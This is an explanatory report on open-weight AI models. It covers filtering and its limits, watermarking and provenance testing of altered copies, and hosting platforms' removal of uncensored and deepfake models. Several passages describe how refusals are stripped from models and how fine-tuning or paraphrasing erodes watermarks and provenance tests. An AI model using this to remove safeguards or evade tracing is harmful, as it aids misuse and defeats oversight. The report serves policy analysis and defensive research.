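The strongest argument for filtering is that it may force the attacker to supply knowledge as well as computing power. Undoing refusals takes only a few examples because the knowledge is still in the model. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find or write a large amount of accurate text on a dangerous subject. The harmless substitute that *Deep Ignorance* used contains over 24,000 documents, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that suitable training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of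 dollars and require considerable expert effort. Real weapons material might be even harder to assemble.

That would stop most individuals, though probably not a government or a wealthy criminal group. This is still a guess, because the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the effort spent collecting such data relates to the danger of the resulting model. A small amount of excellent material might be enough to make a model dangerous.

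Size also offers some protection. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, over 400 times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning it would require many more processors and people who know how to use them together. Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest open-weight models this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But the protection comes from the price of hardware rather than from anything the developer did, and it shrinks as computing gets cheaper and small models become more capable.

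### Locked and encrypted models

If safeguards in the weights don't last, a developer could try to restrict which machines can run the weights. One proposal, hardware locking, ties a model to particular secure processors. The processor checks that the model has permission to run, and the same files would be useless on another machine. Companies already protect some ordinary software this way.

A second proposal relies on homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data while they remain encrypted. The developer would publish the weights only in encrypted form, and only the developer could encrypt questions for the model. Anyone could hold the files, but they would have to send each question to the developer, which could refuse to encrypt it. This would restore much of the control a developer loses by publishing unencrypted weights.

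Neither homomorphic encryption nor hardware locking has been shown to work for the most capable models. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems for homomorphic encryption can handle models with tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion, over a thousand times as many. Hardware locking would require specialised processors that many users and smaller developers don't have, and somebody would have to maintain the system as models and machines change. The researchers expect both techniques to be useful in niche applications at best.

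Even if the two techniques worked perfectly, they would remove much of what makes open weights valuable. A hospital that must send each question to the developer for encryption depends on the developer again, and a researcher cannot freely examine encrypted weights. Casper and colleagues therefore don't consider such a model open-weight in the usual sense. They discuss the techniques as possible stages before a full release, when the developer still wants to watch how people use the model. Neither technique restricts anyone once the developer publishes the ordinary weights.

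### One altered copy is enough

A safeguard can still be useful even if a skilled person could eventually remove it. Most people who might misuse a model have never fine-tuned one, and some will give up if the model they download refuses to help. Others will try to remove the safeguard but make mistakes, waste money or draw attention to themselves.

Unlike a burglar, who has to open each door separately, someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered version for everyone else to download without any skill. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modification can spread a compromised model to many users. Suppose that removing a safeguard costs 50,000 dollars, including the expert data. If 5,000 people download the result, that comes to 10 dollars each, and they don't have to pay it. The safeguard's strength therefore depends on how well it resists the most capable person willing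 to share the altered model.

Willingness to share therefore matters as much as skill. Hobbyists have already published thousands of models with their refusals removed. But a government that has spent heavily on rebuilding weapons knowledge in a filtered model has good reason to keep the result to itself, and so does a criminal group that wants an advantage over its rivals. Filtering could keep dangerous knowledge from the general public for some time even if a few well-funded groups have recovered it. This protection depends on none of them publishing or losing the files, and the developer has no influence over that.

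A safeguard can also be useful if it only delays modification. If an altered version takes six months to appear, software companies have six months to repair flaws that the original model helped them find. Refusals offer almost no delay, given that one toolmaker claims to have removed Gemma 4's within 90 minutes. A good filter might offer more, but nobody knows how much more for a frontier model.

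Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, but others can pay a company such as abliteration.ai to run a published copy for them. A model's size may therefore do little to limit the damage from publishing it.

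## Can a modified copy be traced to its source?

People who upload an altered model can rename it and say nothing about where it came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) concludes that most models in public collections such as Hugging Face lack the documentation needed to establish their origin. Investigators often have to work out the origin from the model itself.

Tracing can mean any of three tasks:

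- recognising a file as an exact copy of a known model
- showing that a changed model descends from a known one
- showing that a particular text or image came from a given model

Investigators also differ in what they can see. A hosting platform has the weights of every model it stores, while a customer of an inference provider sees only the model's answers. Someone who finds a suspicious social media post may have only a few dozen words and not know the prompt that produced them.

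### Exact copies

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files almost never share one. A hosting platform can therefore keep a list of the hashes of banned models and check each upload against it without running the model, with practically no risk of a false match.

Comparing hashes fails as soon as anything in the file changes. Changing one weight among billions gives a completely different hash, which doesn't show that the two files are nearly identical. An uploader can defeat the check unintentionally by fine-tuning the model or by quantising it, a routine conversion that stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

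Hashes are still useful against leaked files and popular altered copies, since most people who pass a model on have no reason to change it. But a hash can't identify an altered copy as a derivative, so someone has to do that by other means before the copy's own hash can be used to find duplicates.

### Marks in the weights

A developer can prepare for tracing by hiding a watermark in the model. In closed models, the software that picks each word usually adds the watermark by slightly favouring certain choices according to a secret key. The developer can later check whether a text contains more of those choices than chance would explain. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that this is useless for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls that software and can switch the watermark off. For these models, the developer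 has to put the watermark in the weights instead.

A mark's required strength depends on its purpose. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) distinguishes detecting the reuse of a model from detecting the text it writes. To detect reuse, the developer can choose which questions to ask the suspect model, so the mark only has to appear in some answers. Detecting text requires a mark that appears in as many answers as possible, because the investigator did not choose the question.

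One method for marking text, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the weights. The noise itself is the secret key. To test a text, the developer takes the original, unmarked model and calculates how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. This list of changes is called the gradient. If the marked model wrote the text, the gradient tends to point in the same direction as the noise, which gives a high score:

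score = (key · gradient) / (σ × length of the gradient)

Here σ is the size of the noise, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. For a text unrelated to the key, the score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Only somebody with the key can run the test, so outsiders must trust the developer's result or obtain the key.

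More noise makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) show in *MarkTune* that the upper limit on the distortion grows with σ² times the number of marked weights, while the chance of missing the mark falls exponentially with that number. Their method starts with weak noise and then trains the model further, rewarding text with a high GaussMark score and penalising departures from good human writing or from the output of a stronger model.

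With Llama 2 7B and news passages of 200 tokens, this raised detection from 71 to 98 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text (lower is better), was 6.55 without a mark, 6.75 with the new method and 6.78 with GaussMark. Another system, described in *OpenMarkX* (2025), reached 92 per cent detection at the same false-positive rate, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell by at most 0.43 percentage points on four standard tests.

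These results are for unchanged models and unedited text. Detection fell to 84 per cent when Zhao and colleagues had a program lightly paraphrase the marked Llama passages, and to 27 per cent with heavier paraphrasing.

Changes to the model can do more damage, because they weaken the watermark in everything it writes afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues put five kinds of watermark into Llama 2 7B, modified it in ways that are common for public models, and tested 100 passages from each version, allowing 5 per cent false positives. Before any changes, they could detect four of the five watermarks in at least 98 per cent of passages. Quantisation and pruning, which deletes less important weights, made little difference. Merging the model with an unmarked one weakened the watermarks, and the effect grew with the unmarked model's share. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text, detection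 rates ranged from 9 to 48 per cent.

Fine-tuning on that scale is cheap, so a hobbyist could erase most of a watermark without knowing it was there. Narrower training weakened the watermarks less. After 500 steps on mathematics, the researchers could still detect them in 18 to 87 per cent of news passages, though they faded faster in mathematical text. A company that adapts a watermarked model to tax law might therefore lose the watermark in its tax answers but keep much of it elsewhere.

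More thorough marking helps somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type model on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked material instead of the usual 40 million. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, they detected 81 to 91 per cent of passages after 2,500 steps of further training on mathematical text, compared with 48 per cent for the usual method. After the same number of steps on general web text, they detected about 60 per cent. Marking a leading model this way would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the benefit would carry over.

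Zhao and colleagues report that their mark remained fairly easy to detect after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. But they used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that had done less damage in the earlier tests, so their result does not show that the mark would survive full fine-tuning. They also found that a second model of the same design acquired most of the mark when they trained it to imitate the marked one, so a watermark may help identify even some distilled models.

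Different keys can distinguish copies of a model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, text made with one key matched another key about as rarely as chance would predict. A developer could give each outside tester a differently marked copy and use the mark to find the source of a leak. This doesn't work for an open release, in which everyone downloads the same file. A developer also can't add a mark to copies that people already have.

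### Family resemblance in the weights

An investigator who has the weights of both the suspected copy and its possible source can compare them without needing a watermark. A modified copy normally starts with the same weights as its source, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Models that different companies trained from scratch don't have similar weights, even if they give similar answers.

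*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* uses regularities in models' weights to reconstruct whole family trees, including which model came from which. The method recovered a graph of more than 500 models and the relations among a set of models in real use. It requires no preparation by the developer, so it can also be applied to models released years ago. But Hugging Face already held over a million models by the time of the study, and success with 500 does not show how often the method would make mistakes across the whole collection.

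The method is also of no use against a company that keeps its weights private and sells only answers.

### Tests that need only answers

Suppose a startup sells access to a model it claims to have trained from scratch, and another developer suspects that the startup's model is a fine-tuned copy of its own. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes sending the same short, random prompts to both models and counting how often they produce the same next token. Any two competent models will often agree, so the test also measures how often the suspected copy agrees with a set of unrelated control models. It reports a match only if the suspected copy agrees with its alleged parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

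For example, the suspect might agree with the alleged parent on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in 80 attempts. With the same proportions over 3,000 prompts, the difference would be 3.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 20,000 attempts. Comparing the suspect with many controls makes it more likely that a difference this large will appear by chance, so the test uses stricter thresholds.

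Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of its matches were correct. With more carefully chosen prompts, 500 per model gave similar results.

With more prompts, the test found more derivatives, but more of its matches were wrong. More data normally reduces a statistical test's errors, but this test measures similarity, and models can be similar for reasons other than descent. Two medical models, for example, may agree because their developers used the same textbooks. With enough prompts, even a slight resemblance of this kind becomes statistically significant.

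The choice of controls matters for the same reason. If the controls are all general chatbots, any two coding models will seem suspiciously close. When the researchers picked four controls at random, only 55 per cent of matches were correct in one collection of models and fewer than 10 per cent in the other, more varied one. Anyone shown a match should ask which controls the tester used.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, consider similarity tests unreliable. They found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. Their own test relies on the random order in which the original model received its training data, which unrelated models are very unlikely to share.

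Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. A developer can use this to test whether a suspect model derives from its own, by taking passages from its training data and measuring the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If the suspect is a derivative, passages that came later in the developer's training should on average get higher probabilities. If it is unrelated, the order of the passages should have no connection to their probabilities, because the developer trained on them in random order. This remains true even if both models were trained on exactly the same texts.

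The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 can't be distinguished from chance over 1,000 passages, but over a million it is ten standard errors from zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training data are public. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most a one in 100 million chance of producing such a strong result. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that a model may have to lose some quality to escape the test. One Pythia model was documented as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test suggested that this was a mistake, because the order of its training data matched the version with duplicates.

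The main obstacle is access to the training data. Most developers of open-weight models keep theirs private, so only they could run the test, and outsiders would have to trust their result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use the idea that shared wrong answers are better evidence of copying than shared right ones. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model and look for those on which it confidently picks the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. They discard questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, and keep the best 40. The suspect model then answers each question four times with the options in different orders, for 160 queries in all. Its score is the share of answers that repeat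 the original's mistakes.

The researchers tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights each. They identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The result held when they varied the models' instructions and settings, as different companies might.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the test by Nikolić and colleagues on the same pairs, and it found only 19 per cent at that false-positive rate. Much of the gap arose because many suspects were given their questions in chat formatting while some of the originals were not, which changed the next token even when the models were related. Without the chat formatting, the best of the older tests found 82 per cent and *Stemma* found 90. Because they developed *Stemma* themselves, an independent test would be useful.

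| Test | Models tested | Result | Queries to the suspect | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Over 600, up to 4 billion weights | 80 to 90% of derivatives found; 90 to 95% of matches correct | 3,000 short prompts, or 500 chosen ones | Access to the alleged parent and suitable controls |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 41 derivatives, 1 to 12 billion weights | Odds of a chance result at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases | 100,000 tokens for Pythia, 5 million for OLMo | The order of the original's training data |
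| Zhang and colleagues | 770 pairs from 56 models, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | 87.8% of related pairs found at 1% false positives | 160 | The original's answer probabilities and an unrelated model |

All three teams tested ordinary derivatives, not models altered to escape detection. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work. Zhang and colleagues assume the suspect model's owner doesn't know the questions, and acknowledge that someone who did could weaken the test.

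Long further training on varied data weakens these tests, even when no one intends to evade them, and major changes to a model's structure can too. Lighter changes should leave more evidence. The 56 models that Zhang and colleagues used included a version of Qwen3 with its refusals removed. Removing refusals barely changes what a model knows about history or chemistry, so many of its characteristic mistakes may survive.

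### Tracing a text without the model

It is harder to trace a text to the model that wrote it when nobody can query that model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of doing so without a watermark. The one that takes less computation looks for short sequences that the text shares with the training data, and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. Even when the model was unchanged, this method needed at least several hundred thousand tokens, so it can't identify which model wrote a single post.

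The other method retrains several copies of the original on the last part of its data, each time in a different order, and tests whether the text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, the typical result would arise by chance about once in 700 times. But in a quarter of the trials the probability was 1 in 17 or higher, which is weak evidence. Retraining is also expensive, and in experiments with very small models the method stopped working once the suspect had received extra training equal to about 1 per cent of the original's.

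For short texts, a watermark is therefore the more practical tool if the developer added one and it has survived. Researchers have also built watermarks for images, audio and video.

### When nearly every model is innocent

An error rate that looks low in an experiment can be far too high for searching a whole hosting platform. Suppose a platform holds 2 million models, of which 2,000 descend from a dangerous one. A test that finds 90 per cent of the descendants will flag 1,800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 1,998,000 models, it will raise 19,980 false alarms, and only about 8 per cent of the flagged models will be descendants.

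| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 19,980 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 1,998 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |

If the platform automatically removed everything the test flagged at the 1 per cent rate, it would take down 11 unrelated models for every descendant it caught and still miss 200 descendants. A flag at that rate can justify a closer look but not removal. Automatic removal is easier to defend at 0.01 per cent, but the platform would still wrongly remove about 200 models and would need to let their owners object.

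The high precision that Nikolić and colleagues report is consistent with this. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, so there were few unrelated models to flag by mistake. On the imaginary platform, only one model in 1,000 is a derivative.

It is also hard to show that a test's false-match rate is as low as 0.01 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, so a single false match amounts to a rate of 0.15 per cent. They would need about 30,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.01 per cent.

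The palimpsest test largely avoids this problem because its false-positive rate follows mathematically from the random shuffling of the training data. At a threshold of 0.01 per cent, it would have detected nearly all the derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues examined. But at 5 million tokens per model, checking 2 million models would take 10 trillion tokens. A platform could run a test that needs less computation on every model, then run the palimpsest test only on the 21,780 models flagged by the first, which would take about 110 billion tokens. The platform would still need to know the order of the dangerous model's training data.

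The same test can be much more informative in a dispute over a single model. If leaked emails and a suspiciously short development time already make it 50 per cent likely that a startup copied the model, a match on a test that detects 90 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models raises the probability to about 99 per cent. But if the investigator knows only that a scan of the platform flagged the startup's model, the probability is still 8 per cent. It would be a serious mistake, in court or elsewhere, to present the 1 per cent error rate as 99 per cent certainty that the model was copied.

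Repeating the test with new prompts adds less than one might expect. If an unrelated model matched because its developer used similar data, it will probably match again. Other kinds of evidence, such as a comparison of the weights or the startup's training records, are more useful. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a *Stemma* score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

### What a match leaves open

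Even a correct match may show only that two models belong to the same family. *Stemma* counts two derivatives of the same original as related, so its score does not show which model came first or which of several modifiers added a harmful ability. A derivative of a dangerous model is also not necessarily dangerous. It may be a translation tool that has kept little of what made the original dangerous.

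An investigator can't tell from a model's weights who changed them. A platform may know which account uploaded a file, but the uploader may have found the altered model elsewhere. To identify the person who altered it, the investigator needs account records, payment details or a witness.

Tracing a copy to its source doesn't identify who used it. If a fraudulent email carries the watermark of an open-weight model, the sender could be any of the people who downloaded it. The watermark doesn't implicate the developer either, since Gloaguen and colleagues point out that users can easily get such a model to write harmful text with a genuine watermark. A missing watermark also proves little, because fine-tuning or editing may have removed it.

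Finally, all of these methods need something to examine: a file, a service that answers questions or a piece of text. A copy on a private computer provides none of these until its owner shares the model or something it has produced. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that their text test that needs less computation could estimate how much of the writing on a social media platform comes from a particular model. That might reveal that many private copies are in use, but not where they are or who has them.

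## Can hosting platforms take a dangerous copy out of circulation?

On a hosting platform, each model has its own page, called a repository. It holds the weights and often a model card, where the uploader explains what the model does and where it came from. Almost anyone can open an account and upload a model, and visitors can download it with a few clicks.

Uploaders can also restrict access to the files. Hugging Face, for instance, lets them require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. But Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain that these details go to the repository's owner. An owner who wants a harmful model to spread has no reason to turn anyone away.

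Popular models rarely stay in one repository. Other users convert them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers, then upload the results under their own accounts. Some platforms also mirror models from their competitors, copying the listing and sometimes the weights. A model may therefore be in many places before anyone complains about it.

A few hosting platforms are the nearest thing to a central point of control. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, calls Hugging Face the primary destination for open models. Thousands of people alter models and far more download them, but most use the same few sites, each of which can delete a repository or close an account.

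### What the platforms forbid

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content that involves minors or was made without the consent of the people it shows. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also take steps in advance to reduce the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content, suspend accounts, and act case by case against models that don't clearly fall into any forbidden category.

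These rules don't clearly cover a language model whose only change is that it no longer refuses requests. The detailed list of restricted content that Hugging Face published in 2023 had no entry for such models, and the company appears to tolerate them, since thousands are now on the site. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Only 16.5 per cent of these uncensored models carried the label "Not For All Audiences", which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

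GitHub mainly hosts code, including Weidmann's software for removing refusals. In 2023 its rules banned content associated with sexual exploitation or abuse. They allowed hacking tools unless someone was using GitHub's servers to deliver malware in an active attack. Neither rule obviously applies to software that alters a language model.

Civitai specialises in image models and judges them mainly by what they depict. According to Gorwa and Veale, the platform had almost no moderation when it opened in late 2022. By mid-2023 it had banned images of child abuse and sexual violence, as well as suggestive images of real people. In 2025 it banned all models designed to imitate real people, whatever the images show.

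Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, compared the rules of seven platforms that host image models, including ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba. ModelScope restricted sexual content, imitations of real people and political misinformation, but had no rule against violence or self-harm. Less is known about language models without refusals on ModelScope, because the main studies counted only those on Hugging Face.

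### From a complaint to a removal

A removal usually starts with a complaint or an automatic scan. Hugging Face lets users flag models. An outside company also scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. That scan protects people who download the file from threats like computer viruses, but a model that is very good at producing abusive images can still pass it.

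The platform then has to work out what the model is. A hash will identify an exact copy of a known file, and provenance tests can help with altered copies. Otherwise the staff depend heavily on the uploader's description, which may not exist. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that stored copies of image models for an outside archive. About 80 per cent had no model card or an empty one, which leaves a moderator with little more than a list of file names.

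The platform must then judge whether the model breaks its rules. Gorwa and Veale distinguish between what a model is intended for, what people have done with it and what they could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to judge, because many uploaders advertise them. Actual misuse mostly happens on other people's computers, where the platform can't see it. Judging a model by what people could do with it would count against almost every capable model, including the originals.

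Hugging Face had no policy for deciding whether to take down a model in June 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned it on posts from a message board known for racism and had used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings but disabling the feature that let visitors try it on the site. After further discussion, the staff blocked all access, and the company later wrote a more detailed content policy.

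By 2025 Hugging Face had clear rules against sexual deepfakes but enforced them unevenly. In July Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models for making pornographic images of celebrities. One, which had been online for almost five months, produced sexual images of an actress that made her look like a teenager. After the journalists sent Hugging Face links to all the models they had reviewed, the company removed some but left others up, and did not ban the people who had uploaded the most. It had told Transformer that its team was always working to identify such content and had asked people to report what they found, but it did not answer when asked whether it also searched for such models itself.

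In this case the platform left reported models online even though its moderators had the exact addresses and several of the models openly broke the rules. The failure therefore had little to do with the difficulty of identifying altered models, and better provenance tests would not have helped.

### Where removed models go

Civitai carried out the largest known removal of models that imitate real people. Most of these models are adapters, small files of extra weights that make a larger image model produce a particular person or style. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that about 15 per cent of the 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025 were designed to imitate a particular person.

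Civitai announced its ban in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also mentions new regulations. Journalists had been reporting on pornographic deepfakes made with Civitai's models since 2023, so pressure from payment processors seems to have worked where bad publicity had not. But these companies have less power over platforms that need them less, such as a volunteer archive that charges nothing.

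The platform gave uploaders short notice before it deleted at least 50,000 models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them in time. In July 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names that did not indicate their purpose. The users had also built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find a link to the new copy.

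The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. This is a minimum, because 404 Media found the copies through the archivists' website and would have missed any stored elsewhere. But many of the deleted models may never have become easy to find again.

In a later, broader study, Wang and colleagues found 23,947 image models that uploaders had advertised for harmful purposes on eight platforms, counting different versions and copies separately. They called a purpose harmful if at least one platform's rules restricted it, so the total includes many models that imitate copyrighted cartoon characters. About three quarters of the models involved sex or nudity, and 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts. The researchers consider the total a minimum because their keyword search would have missed models with innocuous descriptions.

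Platforms themselves had mirrored about 41 per cent of the models from other sites. One archive, which publishes no content rules, listed 8,318 models, including 997 that Civitai had already removed. The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere and keeps its own copies mainly on Hugging Face. A model that has broken one platform's rules may therefore remain on another platform that also forbids it.

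People also moved models very quickly, adding a large batch from Civitai to the archive the day after the site tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new harmful models on Civitai in April and 446 in May. These counts give no sign of an immediate deterrent effect, though they can't show what would have happened without the new rules.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original language models without refusals on Hugging Face, and 8,164 repackaged versions of such models. One uploader had published 192 originals, and other people had made about 1,800 further versions of them. Deleting the uploader's repositories would have left those 1,800 online.

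10a Labs argues that repackaging is also where the platform has the most leverage. Over a thousand accounts had published original models without refusals, but only three had produced 52 per cent of the repackaged versions. One of the three, with 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs believes that copies survive elsewhere, but does not report how many it could still find. It used an AI model to classify the repositories and did not check the results by hand, so its counts are approximate.

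### Does a late removal achieve anything?

Casper and colleagues point out that a model can become much less accessible when a company stops offering it. But anyone who has already downloaded the model can upload it again, and after five months online, it may be on thousands of computers.

Removal could deter people who would use a harmful model if it were one click away but won't go looking for it. After Civitai's ban, someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found the new copies. But anyone who knew about the archivists' website could find a model and see sample images almost as easily as before. Removal therefore works best against people with no connection to the communities that share these models. That group may well include a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, but probably not an experienced maker of abusive images.

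10a Labs provides some indirect evidence that convenience matters. It found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend language models without refusals. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program with its own library of models that users can install with a single command. It began before easier software led to a surge in altered models. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

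If developers mostly use whatever is easiest to install, removing a model from a popular library should reduce its use even if the files remain available elsewhere. But interest in AI applications was growing rapidly in the same period, and 10a Labs did not test what happens when a library drops a model. Some developers would install another one.

None of these studies compares downloads before and after a removal, including downloads of the new copies, which would be the most useful evidence. Wang and colleagues report that models on the archive averaged about 23,000 downloads, compared with 1,500 on Civitai, but these totals don't separate downloads before a removal from those after it. Public download figures are also imprecise. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relied instead on Hugging Face's internal data because the company had removed duplicates from them.

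Average download counts can mislead because a few models are far more popular than most. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads for each uncensored language model, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular model had 2.6 million, so the top ten must account for at least 14 per cent of all downloads. Removing a few popular models could therefore affect more people than removing thousands of obscure ones, unless users just switch to the next most popular.

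The value of removing a model also depends on how hard it is to replace. Deleting every language model without refusals would do little to stop anyone who can make a new one with Weidmann's software. He told NPR that he is working to keep the software available even if platforms take down the altered models. Deleting a model that somebody had retrained for weapons work at great expense would be far more worthwhile, especially within hours of its upload, when few people have a copy.

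Platforms could act faster if they shared the hashes of models they have removed and told one another about takedowns, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of hashes for the models that Civitai deleted, and 404 Media used their data to find the copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have checked its files against the same list. Hashes would catch many re-uploads by archivists, because archivists want to preserve the original files. Sharing hashes would not help with an archive whose operators don't want to cooperate.

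### Removing the wrong model

Faster removal also means more mistakes, and many models without refusals have legitimate uses in security testing and police work. Deleting every harmful model would also make it harder for researchers to study them. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested 170 of the image models they had found and confirmed that these produced more harmful pictures than the originals.

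10a Labs classified 25 per cent of the 1,643 GitHub applications it found as explicitly malicious. It considered the other 75 per cent ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. These included many general chatbots and tools for processing documents. Some of their developers may only have wanted a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests. If a platform removed the models behind all 1,643 applications, it would disrupt three ambiguous projects for every malicious one.

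Closing the accounts that repackage the most models would also affect harmless work. One of the three largest such accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and only a small share lack refusals. Its owner mostly converts ordinary models into formats people can run at home.

GitHub has faced two disputes over removing ordinary software. In 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice that the complaint was wrong, and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers fight such claims. In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software while hackers were exploiting the same flaws. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a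 narrower rule than it had first proposed.

Takedowns can also suppress political speech. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. It said the model was based on a project whose licence banned political uses. It later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from China in 2021, and many of the models it was asked to remove were still available in Europe two years later. Civitai's ban on imitating real people also applied to two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire.

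*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) proposes that platforms require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. This would protect private individuals without making them search for models of themselves and complain about each one. But politicians such as Putin are unlikely to consent to satire, so the rule would need an exception for public figures that still prohibited pornographic deepfakes of actresses. An exception based on how people use the model would be hard to enforce, because the same model can produce a political cartoon or a sexual image.

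Automatic removal by keyword would be particularly error-prone. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms associated with sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. One of the terms was "realistic", which also describes many harmless image models. Some uploaders exploit crude filters. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose descriptions contained long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The uploaders hoped that if somebody copied the models to a strictly moderated platform, its filters would delete the copies.

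If a model has serious uses that are both beneficial and harmful, a platform could control access itself by hiding the model from search results and approving only people whose identity and purpose it had checked. Researchers and security teams could still get the model, but casual users would lose access. The checks would take staff time, and a small laboratory or independent researcher might wait weeks for approval or never get it. An approved user could also leak the files, though the platform would at least have a list of everyone who had downloaded them.

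## Can a copy that is already running be detected and stopped?

Removing a model from a hosting platform does not affect copies that people are already running. Whether anyone besides the user can notice what a copy is doing, or switch it off, depends mainly on who owns the machine it runs on. The owner may be an inference provider, a cloud company that rents out computers, or the user.

### Who can see a running copy

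An inference provider sees the most of how a copy is used because it runs the model itself. It can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can.

Nothing compels most providers to use these powers. In September 2026 *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, compared the published documentation of five prominent providers: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None documented applying a safety filter to every question and answer. Where they offered filters, customers could generally configure them or had to add them themselves. The companies may monitor more than they publish. But many providers sell access to the same models, and RUSI points out that a determined criminal can look for a provider that doesn't filter.

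A cloud company sees much less. It rents out processors and storage, and the customer installs the model. The company knows who pays the bill, how many processors the customer uses and how much data moves in and out. It doesn't normally see the questions put to the model, and the usage figures may look much the same whether the model is summarising contracts or writing malware. The company could inspect its customers' machines more closely, but many businesses and governments would take their work elsewhere if it did. It can turn off the rented machines, but the customer can start again with another company if it has stored the files elsewhere.

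Many inference providers rent their processors from a cloud company, which knows the provider but not the people who use the model. Turning off the machines to stop misuse would therefore also cut off every innocent customer.

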